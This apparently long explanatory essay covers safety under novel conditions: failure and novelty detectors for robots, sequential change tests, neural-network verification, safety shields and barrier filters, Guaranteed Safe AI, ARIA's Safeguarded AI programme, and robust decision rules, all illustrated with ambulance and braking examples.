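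Zhu and colleagues always tested the detector on a task it had not seen in training, which makes the result more convincing, but the training data included all seven kinds of alteration. A distance-based detector that had seen only ordinary situations scored an altered situation higher than an ordinary one 82% of the time, compared with 95% for the trained detector. The lower figure is probably the better guide to performance on a new kind of alteration, though neither figure is a guarantee.

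### Too many alarms

Even a good detector can be useless if novelty is rare. Suppose a system makes one million decisions a day, of which 100 are novel, and its detector catches 95% of novel cases with a false-alarm rate of 5%:

- 95 of the 100 novel decisions raise an alarm.
- 49,995 of the 999,900 ordinary decisions also raise one.
- Of the 50,090 alarms, 0.2% are real, or about one in 527.

If a person needs 30 seconds to check each alarm, checking the day's alarms takes 417 hours, or 52 people working eight-hour shifts. They would have to stay alert through hundreds of false alarms for each real one. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%. Raising the detector's threshold can achieve that, but the detector then misses more novel cases.

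In a disaster, a larger share of decisions is novel. If that share is 20%, the same detector raises 230,000 alarms, and 83% of them are real. Most alarms are then worth answering, but there are nearly five times as many, and the staff may have learned to dismiss them. San Francisco's blackout overloaded Waymo's remote staff in a similar way.

### Novelty that does no harm

Many new conditions are harmless. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the robot still completed its task in 751 of the 1,400 altered situations. A new arrangement was the hardest alteration to detect but also the least harmful, with the robot failing in 27.5% of those runs, compared with 77.5% of runs with a moved camera. Flehmig and colleagues point out that flagging every change in the inputs produces many false alarms, since a robust system should handle some of these changes correctly. They propose giving a human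 operator information about the system's internal workings along with each alarm, because the alarm alone doesn't show what effect the change will have.

Another approach is to predict failure directly. Zhu and colleagues built a second detector that also uses the robot's movements. After 60 actions, it identified 70.7% of the runs that would fail, with false alarms on 12.5% of those that would succeed. These rates apply only if the operator checks the prediction at that moment. If any warning during the first 60 actions counts as an alarm, the detector catches 83.5% of the failures but also interrupts 50.7% of the successful runs.

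Some failures involve no visible novelty. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines a feature-space distance with a check on whether a robot's successive plans agree, and raises an alarm if either passes its threshold. The paper tests this method on six real-robot tasks. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of failures caught. Averaged over all levels of recall, precision on a task with cups was 0.93 when one model controlled the robot and 0.63 when another did. The two models may also have failed at different rates, which affects this measure, so the gap may not be entirely due to detection. Even so, a buyer can't assume that a detector will work as well after the model controlling the robot changes.

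### Detecting a lasting change

An operator may care more about whether conditions have changed for good than about single strange inputs. Sequential tests accumulate evidence over many cases, and the usual method resembles gambling. For example, a gambler might start with $1 and bet that a dispatch system's prediction errors are getting larger. Her money doubles whenever the newest error is among the largest 20% so far and shrinks by a quarter otherwise. If nothing has changed, each error is equally likely to take any rank, so the bet is fair (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1), and the process is called a martingale.

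Ville's inequality states that a gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and never goes into debt has a probability of at most α of ever reaching $1/α. If the alarm sounds when the gambler reaches $100, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the test runs. This is far better than a 5% false-alarm rate on every decision. But the test needs a lasting change to sound the alarm, and a single novel call in a million barely changes the gambler's total.

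The delay before a real change raises the alarm has no comparable limit. If 60% of new errors suddenly fall among the largest 20%, the gambler's $1 typically grows to $100 in about 15 calls. If only 30% do, it takes about 700. If 25% do, her money tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound, even though the errors have become larger.

A long quiet period makes the delay worse because the gambler has been losing money all along. After 1,000 ordinary calls she typically has about $10⁻⁴⁰ left, so even the large change takes at least 320 calls to detect instead of 15. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, proved that the delay of standard tests can grow in proportion to the time before the change. Their solution is to start a fresh bet at every step and combine the results. If the change comes after T cases, the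 delay is then roughly

ln T / KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount of evidence that each new case provides against the old distribution. They also proved that, for late changes in their setting, no test with the same control of false alarms can do better to a first approximation.

For a normal distribution whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, KL = δ²/2. With T = 10,000, the formula gives these rough delays:

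| Shift in the mean | Cases before the alarm | Time at 1,000 calls a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 18 | under half an hour |
| 0.1 | 1,800 | about two days |
| 0.01 | 184,000 | six months |

The delay in detecting a shift grows without limit as the shift gets smaller. A small shift in the average can still be dangerous if it comes from a large change in a few rare calls.

These tests also respond to harmless changes. Ordinary rush hours make the data non-exchangeable, so an alarm about them would be correct but useless. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead uses bets to test whether the system's average loss exceeds a chosen limit. If the limit is a 5% failure rate, for example, the gambler's money could grow by a factor of 5.75 after each failure and shrink to 0.75 of its value after each success. This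 bet is fair when the true failure rate is 5%. Three failures at the start would turn $1 into about $190 and trigger an alarm set at $100. The false-alarm guarantee holds under any shift that keeps the expected loss within the limit.

To use this test, the operator has to learn the true outcome of each decision. A dispatch centre soon finds out when an ambulance arrived, but may take weeks to learn that a patient went to the wrong hospital. The test also relies on failures as evidence, so it can raise an alarm only after some have happened. That may be acceptable for late ambulances, but not when the first failure would kill many people.

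### When waiting does harm

A detector is useful only if the system can do something safer when the detector finds unfamiliar conditions. Often the system abstains and leaves the decision to a person. Whether that is wise depends on how long the person takes to respond.

Suppose dispatch software has to choose a hospital, a wrong choice delays the patient by ten minutes, and a human dispatcher would always choose correctly. If the software's choice is wrong with probability p, acting immediately delays the patient by 10p minutes on average. Asking the dispatcher delays the patient by w minutes, the wait for an answer, so the software should ask only if w is less than 10p. With a wait of 30 seconds, it should ask whenever p is above 5%. With a wait of five minutes, it should ask only if p is above 50%, and with a wait of ten minutes or more, it should never ask. Because the wait depends on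 how busy the dispatchers are, no fixed confidence threshold is right on both quiet and busy days.

In novel conditions the software's estimate of p may be far too low, for the same reasons that confidence scores fail. The length of the queue is much easier to measure. An operator can at least make sure that each system knows the current wait before it adds another request. (Whether agents built on language models can predict their own failures is the subject of a later section.)

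More accurate detection can also take time that the system doesn't have. In the robot experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the failure detector ranked a run that would fail above one that would succeed 69% of the time after 10 actions, 77% after 30 and 85% after 60. A robot arm on a table can usually continue for 60 actions or pause while the detector collects more evidence, but a patient in cardiac arrest can't wait for a monitor to do the same.

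Detecting that conditions are novel doesn't identify the safe response. A self-driving car should stop in front of a fire hose, but stopping on the only road out of a wildfire would block everyone behind it. If the car's only fallback is to stop, even a perfect detector would make it stop in both cases.

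## What can a mathematical proof of safety cover?

Tests and novelty detectors rely on samples, so they provide little evidence about cases unlike those sampled. A mathematical proof can cover every case in a set, including cases nobody has tried, as long as the set is defined exactly.

Suppose a driverless car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and its brakes slow it by 7 m/s². It stops after v²/(2 × 7) = 15²/14, or about 16 metres. Define its margin as

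h = gap − v²/14,

the distance to a stationary obstacle minus the distance the car needs to stop. During full braking, the gap shrinks by v metres per second, and so does the stopping distance. The margin therefore stays constant until the car stands still, when it equals the remaining gap. A car that starts to brake before h drops below zero never hits the obstacle. This is true for every speed and every gap, which no number of test drives could establish.

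On ice, the same brakes might decelerate the car at only 1 m/s². The car would need about 112 metres to stop, so it would hit an obstacle 16 metres away at 13.9 m/s, almost its original speed. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that the brakes achieve 7 m/s², which is false here. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the error, because the error is in the description of the road.

### Checking a neural network over a region of inputs

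A neural network is a long calculation built from simple steps, so a proof can establish facts about its output for a whole region of inputs. Most of its units, called neurons, compute a weighted sum and replace it with zero if it is negative.

Suppose we want to prove that a tiny network's output never exceeds 1.5. The network has one input x between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise, another does the same for −x, and the network adds the two. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is too loose because it ignores that the two neurons are never active together. If we split the input range at x = 0, one neuron is always off in each half, so the output is at most 1 and the proof is complete.

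The best verification programs generally compute bounds, split the region wherever the bounds are too loose, and repeat until they have a proof, find an input that breaks the property, or run out of time. In the worst case, the number of on-off combinations to check doubles with each added neuron.

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 neural networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. When Katz and colleagues verified properties of these networks in 2017, some checks took days and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs have now solved all 186 checks, with a limit of about two minutes for each. The properties held in 139 cases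 and failed in 47.

The networks in the competition ranged in size from about 100 adjustable numbers, or parameters, to 138 million. The best program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, or 94%. It solved 63% of the checks in a set built to include very hard ones. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with an AI coding tool, came second overall. It solved 3,108 checks and made no recorded errors.

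Among the other programs, the organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. Many programs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an answer very close to the limit can depend on the machine. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require each program to output a proof that a separate checker can confirm.

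The more serious limit for novel conditions is that the proofs cover only small regions of possible inputs. In one set of checks, a network must recognise an object in a room as the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Other checks let every pixel of a photograph change slightly. One network for small photographs classified 84% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove for 66% that no change of up to 0.8% of the brightness range would make the network's answer wrong. A network trained to handle changes of up to 3% classified 57% correctly, and the proofs for changes of that size covered 35%.

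Realistic changes are often much larger. A traffic-sign network in the competition recognised 96% of German signs but only 82% of Chinese ones, even after its developers removed every type of Chinese sign without a German counterpart. A proof about small pixel changes to photographs of German signs does not cover photographs of Chinese ones.

### Overriding unsafe actions

Instead of proving that a large network always behaves well, engineers can leave it unproved and add a smaller component that overrides it. One such component is a shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues applied to learning systems in 2018. It needs a model with a limited number of situations, and it works as follows:

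1. Mark every situation that counts as an accident.
2. Mark every situation in which each available action could lead to a marked one. Repeat until no new situations qualify.
3. While the system runs, block any action that could lead to a marked situation.

For example, a warehouse robot drives towards a wall at up to three cells per step and can change its speed by one cell per step. If it has no free cells left and a speed of 2, it will crash, because it has to move at least one more cell. If it has two free cells and a speed of 3, slowing to 2 leads to that state, so step 2 marks this state too. A robot with five free cells and a speed of 2 may keep its speed. If the learned controller selects acceleration to 3, the shield blocks it, because the robot would then have two free cells left at a speed of 3.

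A barrier function does the same job for quantities that vary continuously. The margin h in the braking proof is an example. Instead of waiting until h reaches zero, a safety filter can limit how fast it shrinks, for instance by requiring

dh/dt ≥ −h,

with time in seconds. For the car, this means that its acceleration must not exceed 7(h/v − 1). At 15 m/s the filter allows the following:

| Gap to the obstacle | Margin h | Limit on the learned controller |
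|---|---|---|
| 46 m | 30 m | may accelerate by up to 7 m/s² |
| 31 m | 15 m | may hold its speed |
| 24 m | 7.5 m | must brake by at least 3.5 m/s² |
| 16 m | 0 m | must brake by 7 m/s² |

If the controller requests more acceleration than the filter allows, the filter substitutes the highest allowed value. The controller can be as complicated as its developers like, because the proof concerns only the filter and the car.

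A third approach uses a simple backup controller that engineers trust, such as one that brakes in a straight line. Before each action, the system checks whether the backup could still reach a safe state afterwards. If it could, the learned controller may act; otherwise, the backup takes over. Aircraft engineers have used this arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, to test new controllers without proving them correct.

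All of these methods depend on correct predictions of what an action will do. On ice, the filter in the table would command braking that the tyres can't deliver. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, points out that methods which build such protection into learning either need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need fully known and differentiable equations of motion, or do not scale to large problems.

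### Computing every reachable state

If an engineer is unsure how well the brakes work, she can use a range of values instead of a single one. Reachability analysis then computes every state the system could be in, given any value in that range. Engineers must also state limits for each disturbance, meaning anything they cannot control, such as wind or road grip.

Suppose the car's speed is between 14.5 and 15.5 m/s, its position is uncertain by 1 metre either way, and the brakes slow it by somewhere between 5 and 7 m/s². The analysis carries the extremes forward one second at a time:

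| Time since braking began | Possible speeds | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 14.5 to 15.5 m/s | −1 to 1 m |
| 1 s | 7.5 to 10.5 m/s | 10 to 14 m |
| 2 s | 0.5 to 5.5 m/s | 14 to 22 m |
| standing still | 0 m/s | 14 to 25 m |

An obstacle 26 metres away is therefore safe, whatever the speed, position and grip within these limits. In this example the extremes are nearly exact. For more complicated systems, the software uses simple shapes that contain every possible state but also some impossible ones, and this excess grows with each step. The result remains safe to use but can become too cautious to be useful.

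Wider limits cover more kinds of novelty, but they make the car drive more cautiously. To include ice, the engineer can lower the minimum braking to 1 m/s², which raises the longest stopping distance from 25 to 121 metres. In city traffic with a gap of 16 metres, the car would then have to drive at about 5.7 m/s (20 km/h), even on a dry summer day. Few people would buy such a car, so engineers choose limits that leave out some conditions, and the guarantee doesn't apply there.

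The equations of motion can also be wrong in ways that no stated range covers. One set of checks in the verification competition concerns a controller that keeps a simplified drone stable. The checks represent the drone with a small neural network trained to imitate its motion. Two programs solved all 80 checks, but the results apply to the network, and someone still has to establish separately how closely it matches a real drone.

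### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this kind of assurance to AI in general. They argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in powerful systems, partly because such systems will create new situations. Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

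They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked as intended. The table gives selected levels:

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics; 5: a specification that holds in every possible world, so no model is needed |
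| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: human judges' intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive properties; 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: none; 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound bound on the failure probability; 10: a proof that people can read and check |

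According to Dalrymple and colleagues, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The braking proof reaches level 10 because anyone who knows school mathematics can check it. Its specification, "do not hit the obstacle", is at level 3, and experts can audit its one-line world model in a minute. The guarantee can still fail on ice, because the levels describe how people built and checked the components and don't measure whether the model fits today's road.

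For driverless cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a full set of driving rules for modelled conditions and a smaller core of safety rules for everything else. A backup system would enforce the core rules, relying on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Monitors would check whether the main assumptions still hold and switch to the backup before those assumptions fail.

### Bengio's bound on harm

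A system could also use several theories of the world at once and learn from experience which are plausible. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed that such a system compute a bound on the probability of harm before each action and reject the action if the bound is too high.

Nobody knows which theory is true, so the system gives each theory a prior probability and updates it as data come in. If the true theory is on the list, the data will tend to raise its probability, and the chance that this probability ever falls to a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. This follows from the same inequality that limits false alarms in sequential tests. In a simple version of the argument, the system keeps every theory whose probability is still more than δ times its prior, and uses the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true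 theory is always among those kept, so the true probability of harm is no higher than the one the system uses.

Suppose the car considers three theories, in which the road is dry, wet or icy and the car can brake at 7, 5 or 1 m/s² respectively. Their prior probabilities are 90%, 9% and 1%, and δ is 5%. At first the car keeps all three theories and leaves 112 metres to stop. It then brakes hard once on an empty stretch and measures 7 m/s², with a typical error of 1 m/s². The probability of ice falls almost to zero, so the car drops that theory. The probability of a wet road falls from 9% to about 1.3%, which is still above the limit of 0.45%, so the car keeps that theory and leaves 22.5 metres, enough to stop on a wet road.

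If ice is removed from the list and the car is on ice, the test braking measures 1 m/s². Neither remaining theory predicts this well, but "wet" comes closer than "dry". Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, the calculation gives "wet" a probability of 99.95%. It contains no error and produces no warning, and the car leaves 22.5 metres to stop when it needs 112.

A longer list of theories reduces this danger but makes the system more cautious, because a single theory that predicts harm can block an action until the data rule that theory out. The theories must also describe how conditions change, since a road that was dry at noon can freeze by evening. For realistic lists, it is usually impossible to update the probabilities exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues expect large neural networks to approximate them better with more computation, but the bound is then only as good as the approximation.

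### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is that nobody has an accurate model of people, living bodies or whole cities. Physics alone is not enough to build one. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

Their main reply is to model uncertain things conservatively. The model can contain a whole set of possible pedestrian behaviours rather than a single prediction, and the verifier must show that the car is safe for every one. This works if the set is small enough. If a pedestrian on the kerb might step out at any moment, a car 5 metres away can drive at no more than 8.4 m/s, and the limit falls to zero as the car gets closer, so it can never pass anyone. It can pass only if the model assumes that pedestrians usually stay on the pavement,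 which a crowd fleeing a fire may not do.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest accounting for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a proved property holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-second steps and an ε of one in a million, the bound is about 92% for a day but only about 7% for 30 days. The formula shows how accurate a model would have to be, but it doesn't help anyone find ε for an earthquake.

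Proponents of safety proofs also argue, more ambitiously, that an AI can only carry out complicated, dangerous plans in a world predictable enough to plan in, so people should be able to model that world too. This argument may apply to some hypothetical disasters, but it is weak for a robotaxi, which can kill someone without any plan to do so.

Proponents of safety proofs also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions, and that in a world model these are at least written down. This is a real advantage, because an inspector can read "braking of at least 5 m/s²" and ask whether that holds on ice. But tests can expose effects that nobody thought to model, because a car on a test track is subject to everything that happens there. A test drive in January could reveal the problem with ice to engineers who had never considered it.

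Even with a perfect world model, the specification can leave out a harm. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, distinguish verification, which means checking whether developers built the system right, from validation, which means checking whether they built the right system. A Waymo that waits at a dark junction satisfies "do not hit anything" even if it holds up an ambulance. Adding "do not block emergency vehicles" fixes that case, but someone has to think of it first. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find situations in which two proposed specifications disagree, so that people can decide which one they meant. They also recommend narrow tasks with short specifications, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

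A proof about the true gap is also useless if the car's sensors misjudge that gap. The reachability example allowed for an error of 1 metre, but a range of distances does not cover a camera mistaking a fire hose for flat debris. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that engineers can specify safety for the whole car even if they cannot formally define a correct image label. This makes the specification easier to write, but the proof still needs an assumption about what the sensors will miss.

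All three problems make it important to check the model while the system runs. If the model predicts that the car will brake at 7 m/s² and it brakes at 1, the model is wrong. But detecting this only when the car brakes 16 metres from an obstacle is too late. The system needs an earlier sign, such as wheels slipping during gentle braking, and then a backup rule with weaker assumptions, such as slowing to 20 km/h. These monitors have the same weaknesses as other novelty detectors.

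### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024, at first under Dalrymple's direction. According to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the original goal was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid or improving clinical trials.

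The plan has changed a good deal since then. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the programme had cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI. Ordinary commercial models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills. He also said the programme would probably not have selected any team.

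In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for this work has gone to software tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Its first application is cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple has become its technical adviser.

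In May 2026 the programme had yet to build the toolkit, so it is too early to judge the results. The move to cybersecurity looks sensible, though. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Engineers design both the software and the rules it must follow, so a mathematical model can match the software far more closely than it could a city street. A decade ago, a DARPA programme showed that verified software can be much harder to attack.

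The tools may also make proofs much easier to produce. One idea is to train a neural network to find a certificate, which is a function (similar to the margin h) whose existence implies safety. Finding a certificate can be very hard, but a small trusted program can check one far more easily. Ammann expects that as machines take over the proofs, people will need to focus on auditing the specifications and assumptions. If so, in the braking example, AI could write the proof in seconds, but someone would still have to check whether its assumptions cover ice.

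### World models that machines learn

If people cannot write an adequate world model, a machine might learn one. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that good predictions do not guarantee safe decisions. Small errors accumulate over a long plan, and a planner tends to pick the actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model wrongly rates 1% of dangerous shortcuts as safe. If its errors are independent, a planner that searches 100 dangerous shortcuts has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the model rates as safe.

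Delgrange proposes agents that learn a world model that a verifier can analyse, and that keep estimating how far the model departs from reality. The agent would accept a new way of acting only if it is an improvement in every model that fits the data. In his example, a delivery robot in a warehouse learns mostly from the main corridor and then considers a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there and the robot has never seen them. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified, so the robot avoids it or collects more data.

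For entirely new surroundings, Delgrange suggests that a language model write a small program describing how the surroundings seem to work. A verifier checks the program against the specification and reports any violations, and the language model revises it. The robot then tries a cautious plan and collects more observations. He presents this as a research agenda and acknowledges that existing methods with similar guarantees need a lot of data and work only in small, simple settings.

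The verifier in this loop can find contradictions between the program and the specification, but only observations can show that the program describes the warehouse correctly. A few observations leave a lot of uncertainty. If the robot makes ten trips through a new corridor without meeting a forklift, and the trips are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on its chance of meeting one on a given trip is still about 26%.

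## How should a system choose when the probabilities are unknown?

Ten clear trips through a corridor aren't enough to determine whether a robot's chance of meeting a forklift there is 1% or 26%, but the robot still has to pick a route. Decision theory's standard rule needs a probability for every outcome, while other rules need only a range of probabilities or none at all. These rules often lead to different choices, so a designer who picks one also decides how much delay to accept in order to protect against a bad outcome.

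### One ambulance, five rules

Suppose an ambulance can cross a bridge, which takes 8 minutes if the bridge is open and 40 if it is closed. It can also take a detour of 15 minutes. If the bridge is closed with probability p, the expected time over the bridge is

8 + 32p minutes.

At p = 10% this is 11.2 minutes, so the bridge is faster on average. The two routes take the same average time at p = 7/32, or about 22%.

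But the dispatcher may have no good reason to believe the 10% figure. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the distinction between known and unknown probabilities to the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight, who both wrote about it in 1921. Knight called the first case risk and the second uncertainty, which he thought nobody could measure.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg proposed a thought experiment in which people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain both preferences. Together they imply that red and black each have a chance below 50% in that urn, yet the two chances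 must add up to 100%.

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule that allows such choices. The decision-maker keeps a set of probability distributions, now often called an ambiguity set, and judges each option by its worst expected result over the set. If someone thinks the second urn could hold 40 to 60 red balls, a $100 bet on either colour from it has a worst expected value of $40, compared with $50 for the first urn.

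For the ambulance, write T(x, z) for the travel time by route x when the bridge is in state z. Besides expected time, four rules are common:

- **Worst case**, which goes back to Abraham Wald in the 1940s: choose the route with the smallest max_z T(x, z).
- **Minimax regret**, from Leonard Savage in 1951: regret is the time lost compared with the best route for that state, T(x, z) − min_x′ T(x′, z). Choose the route whose largest regret is smallest.
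- **Conditional value at risk**: choose the route with the best average over the worst share α of outcomes. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that this average equals min_t {t + E[max(T − t, 0)]/α}.
- **Worst expected time**, the rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler: choose the route with the smallest max_P E_P[T(x, z)], where P ranges over the ambiguity set.

The detour takes 7 minutes longer than the bridge route if the bridge is open, and the bridge route takes 25 minutes longer if it is closed, so the largest regret is 7 minutes for the detour and 25 for the bridge. If the probability of closure, p, is 10%, half of the worst 20% of bridge trips meet a closed bridge and half an open one, so they average (40 + 8)/2 = 24 minutes. If the dispatcher knows only that p lies between 5% and 40%, the worst expected time over the bridge is 8 + 32 × 0.4 = 20.8 minutes.

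| Rule | Bridge | Detour | Choice | Detour preferred if shorter than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected time at p = 10% | 11.2 | 15 | bridge | 11.2 minutes |
| Worst expected time, p from 5% to 40% | 20.8 | 15 | detour | 20.8 minutes |
| Average of the worst 20% at p = 10% | 24 | 15 | detour | 24 minutes |
| Largest regret | 25 | 7 | detour | 24 minutes |
| Worst case | 40 | 15 | detour | 40 minutes |

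All four cautious rules favour the detour here, but the last column shows how much they differ. The worst-case rule would still favour the detour if it took 39 minutes, even though it would then be 31 minutes slower than the bridge when the bridge is open and only one minute faster when it is closed.

Unlike the other rules, conditional value at risk still needs a probability. At p = 2%, the average of the worst 20% falls to 11.2 minutes, which makes the bridge the better choice. However, conditional value at risk is closely related to ambiguity sets. Kuhn and colleagues describe a theorem from financial mathematics showing that coherent risk measures, a large class, are worst-case expectations over particular sets of distributions. For the worst 20%, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than five times as likely as the estimate does. If the estimated probability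 of a closure is 10%, the set allows up to 50%, and 8 + 32 × 0.5 is again 24 minutes. But an estimated probability of zero stays at zero when multiplied by five, so an outcome with that estimate has no effect on the result.

### Fitting the set of probabilities to data

Distributionally robust optimisation applies the worst-expected-result rule to problems with many variables, such as where to station every ambulance in a city. Kuhn and colleagues credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a newspaper seller should buy if he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so the set of all distributions that match them includes implausible ones. Many later methods instead use every distribution within some distance, or radius, of the distribution in the records.

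A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from 8 minutes to 40 gives a distance of 0.1 × 32 = 3.2 minutes. A radius of 3.2 minutes around the 10% estimate therefore includes a closure probability of 20%, and the ambulance switches to the detour at a radius of 3.8 minutes.

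Data can determine the radius. *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2023) describes how to pick it so that the set contains the true distribution with a prescribed probability, provided that the samples are independent and come from that distribution. The bridge needs only a bound on one number. By Hoeffding's inequality, if a share p̂ of n independent trips found the bridge closed, then with 95% confidence

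p ≤ p̂ + √(ln 20 / 2n).

If the records show the bridge closed on 10% of trips, the worst expected time depends on the number of trips as follows:

| Recorded trips | Upper limit on p | Worst expected time over the bridge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.2% | 15.1 minutes | detour |
| 1,000 | 13.9% | 12.4 minutes | bridge |
| 10,000 | 11.2% | 11.6 minutes | bridge |

With 100 trips, the choice depends on which bound is used. *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets* (2023) points out that Hoeffding's bound adds the same amount whatever the samples contain, which can be too cautious when there are few samples. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 16%, and at that limit the bridge is the better choice.

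Better methods shrink the set faster, but they too correct for sampling error. In *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), for example, the valid radius falls to zero as independent calibration data accumulate. This is right if tomorrow's trips come from the same source as the recorded ones. But suppose all 10,000 trips took place on ordinary days, and an earthquake then raises the probability that the bridge is closed to 50%. The set includes closure probabilities only up to 11.2%, and more data from ordinary days would make it smaller still. The "robust" choice is therefore still the bridge, with a true expected time of 24 minutes.

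The range from 5% to 40% would have led to the detour, but no amount of data from ordinary days can support the 40%, so somebody has to judge how bad things could get. The form of the set also affects which outcomes it can include. Sets that limit how much each recorded probability can grow exclude anything absent from the records. A Wasserstein set can include a travel time of 55 minutes that no crew has ever reported, but it can't include an outcome that isn't a travel time.

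### Choices that follow one another

An ambulance service makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects the next. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which lists the states a system can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. In 2005 Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, published versions in which these probabilities are uncertain. A robust plan satisfies

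V(s) = min_a [c(s, a) + max_P Σ P(s′) V(s′)],

where V(s) is the worst expected cost from state s onwards, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and P ranges over an ambiguity set for that state and action.

This is practical to compute because the calculation finds the worst P separately for each state and action, but that separation can make the plan too cautious. Suppose a trip crosses two such bridges, and a storm will hit either the northern or the southern one. The closure probability is 40% for the bridge the storm hits and 5% for the other, so the expected time is 16 + 32 × 0.45 = 30.4 minutes. The robust calculation assumes 40% at both bridges, which can't happen, and gets 41.6 minutes. If another road avoids both bridges and takes 35 minutes, the plan will use it even though the bridge route is faster on average.

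### Are the cautious rules too cautious?

Critics often say that worst-case rules lead to inaction. A driverless car can almost always avoid hitting anything by standing still, so a rule that considers only the worst collision may never let it move. Kuhn and colleagues note that robust optimisation can be too conservative because it treats every listed outcome alike and considers only the worst one.

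The rules can also be arbitrary. If an analyst adds a one-in-a-million flood in which the detour takes 60 minutes, the worst-case rule switches to the bridge. With an ambiguity set, the choice depends on whether the set's upper end is above or below 22%, and two reasonable people could easily put it at 20% and 25%.

A Bayesian would replace the set with a probability distribution over p. The expected time then depends only on the mean of that distribution. If every value from 5% to 40% is equally plausible, the mean is 22.5% and the expected time over the bridge is 15.2 minutes, so the detour is a few seconds faster on average. This method always gives an answer, but it assumes that all values in the range are equally plausible, which is no easier to justify than the range itself.

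Minimax regret partly answers the charge of paralysis because it counts time lost through caution. With a 39-minute detour, the largest regret is 31 minutes for the detour and one minute for the bridge, so the ambulance crosses the bridge. But the rule has an odd defect, which is that an option nobody uses can change the choice between the other two. Suppose the detour takes 15 minutes and the bridge route takes only 25 when the bridge is closed. The largest regrets are then 10 minutes for the bridge and 7 for the detour, so the ambulance takes the detour. Now add a helicopter that takes 3 minutes in calm weather and 60 in the storms that close the bridge. The detour's largest regret rises to 12 minutes while the bridge's stays at 10, so the ambulance switches to the bridge even though the helicopter isn't used.

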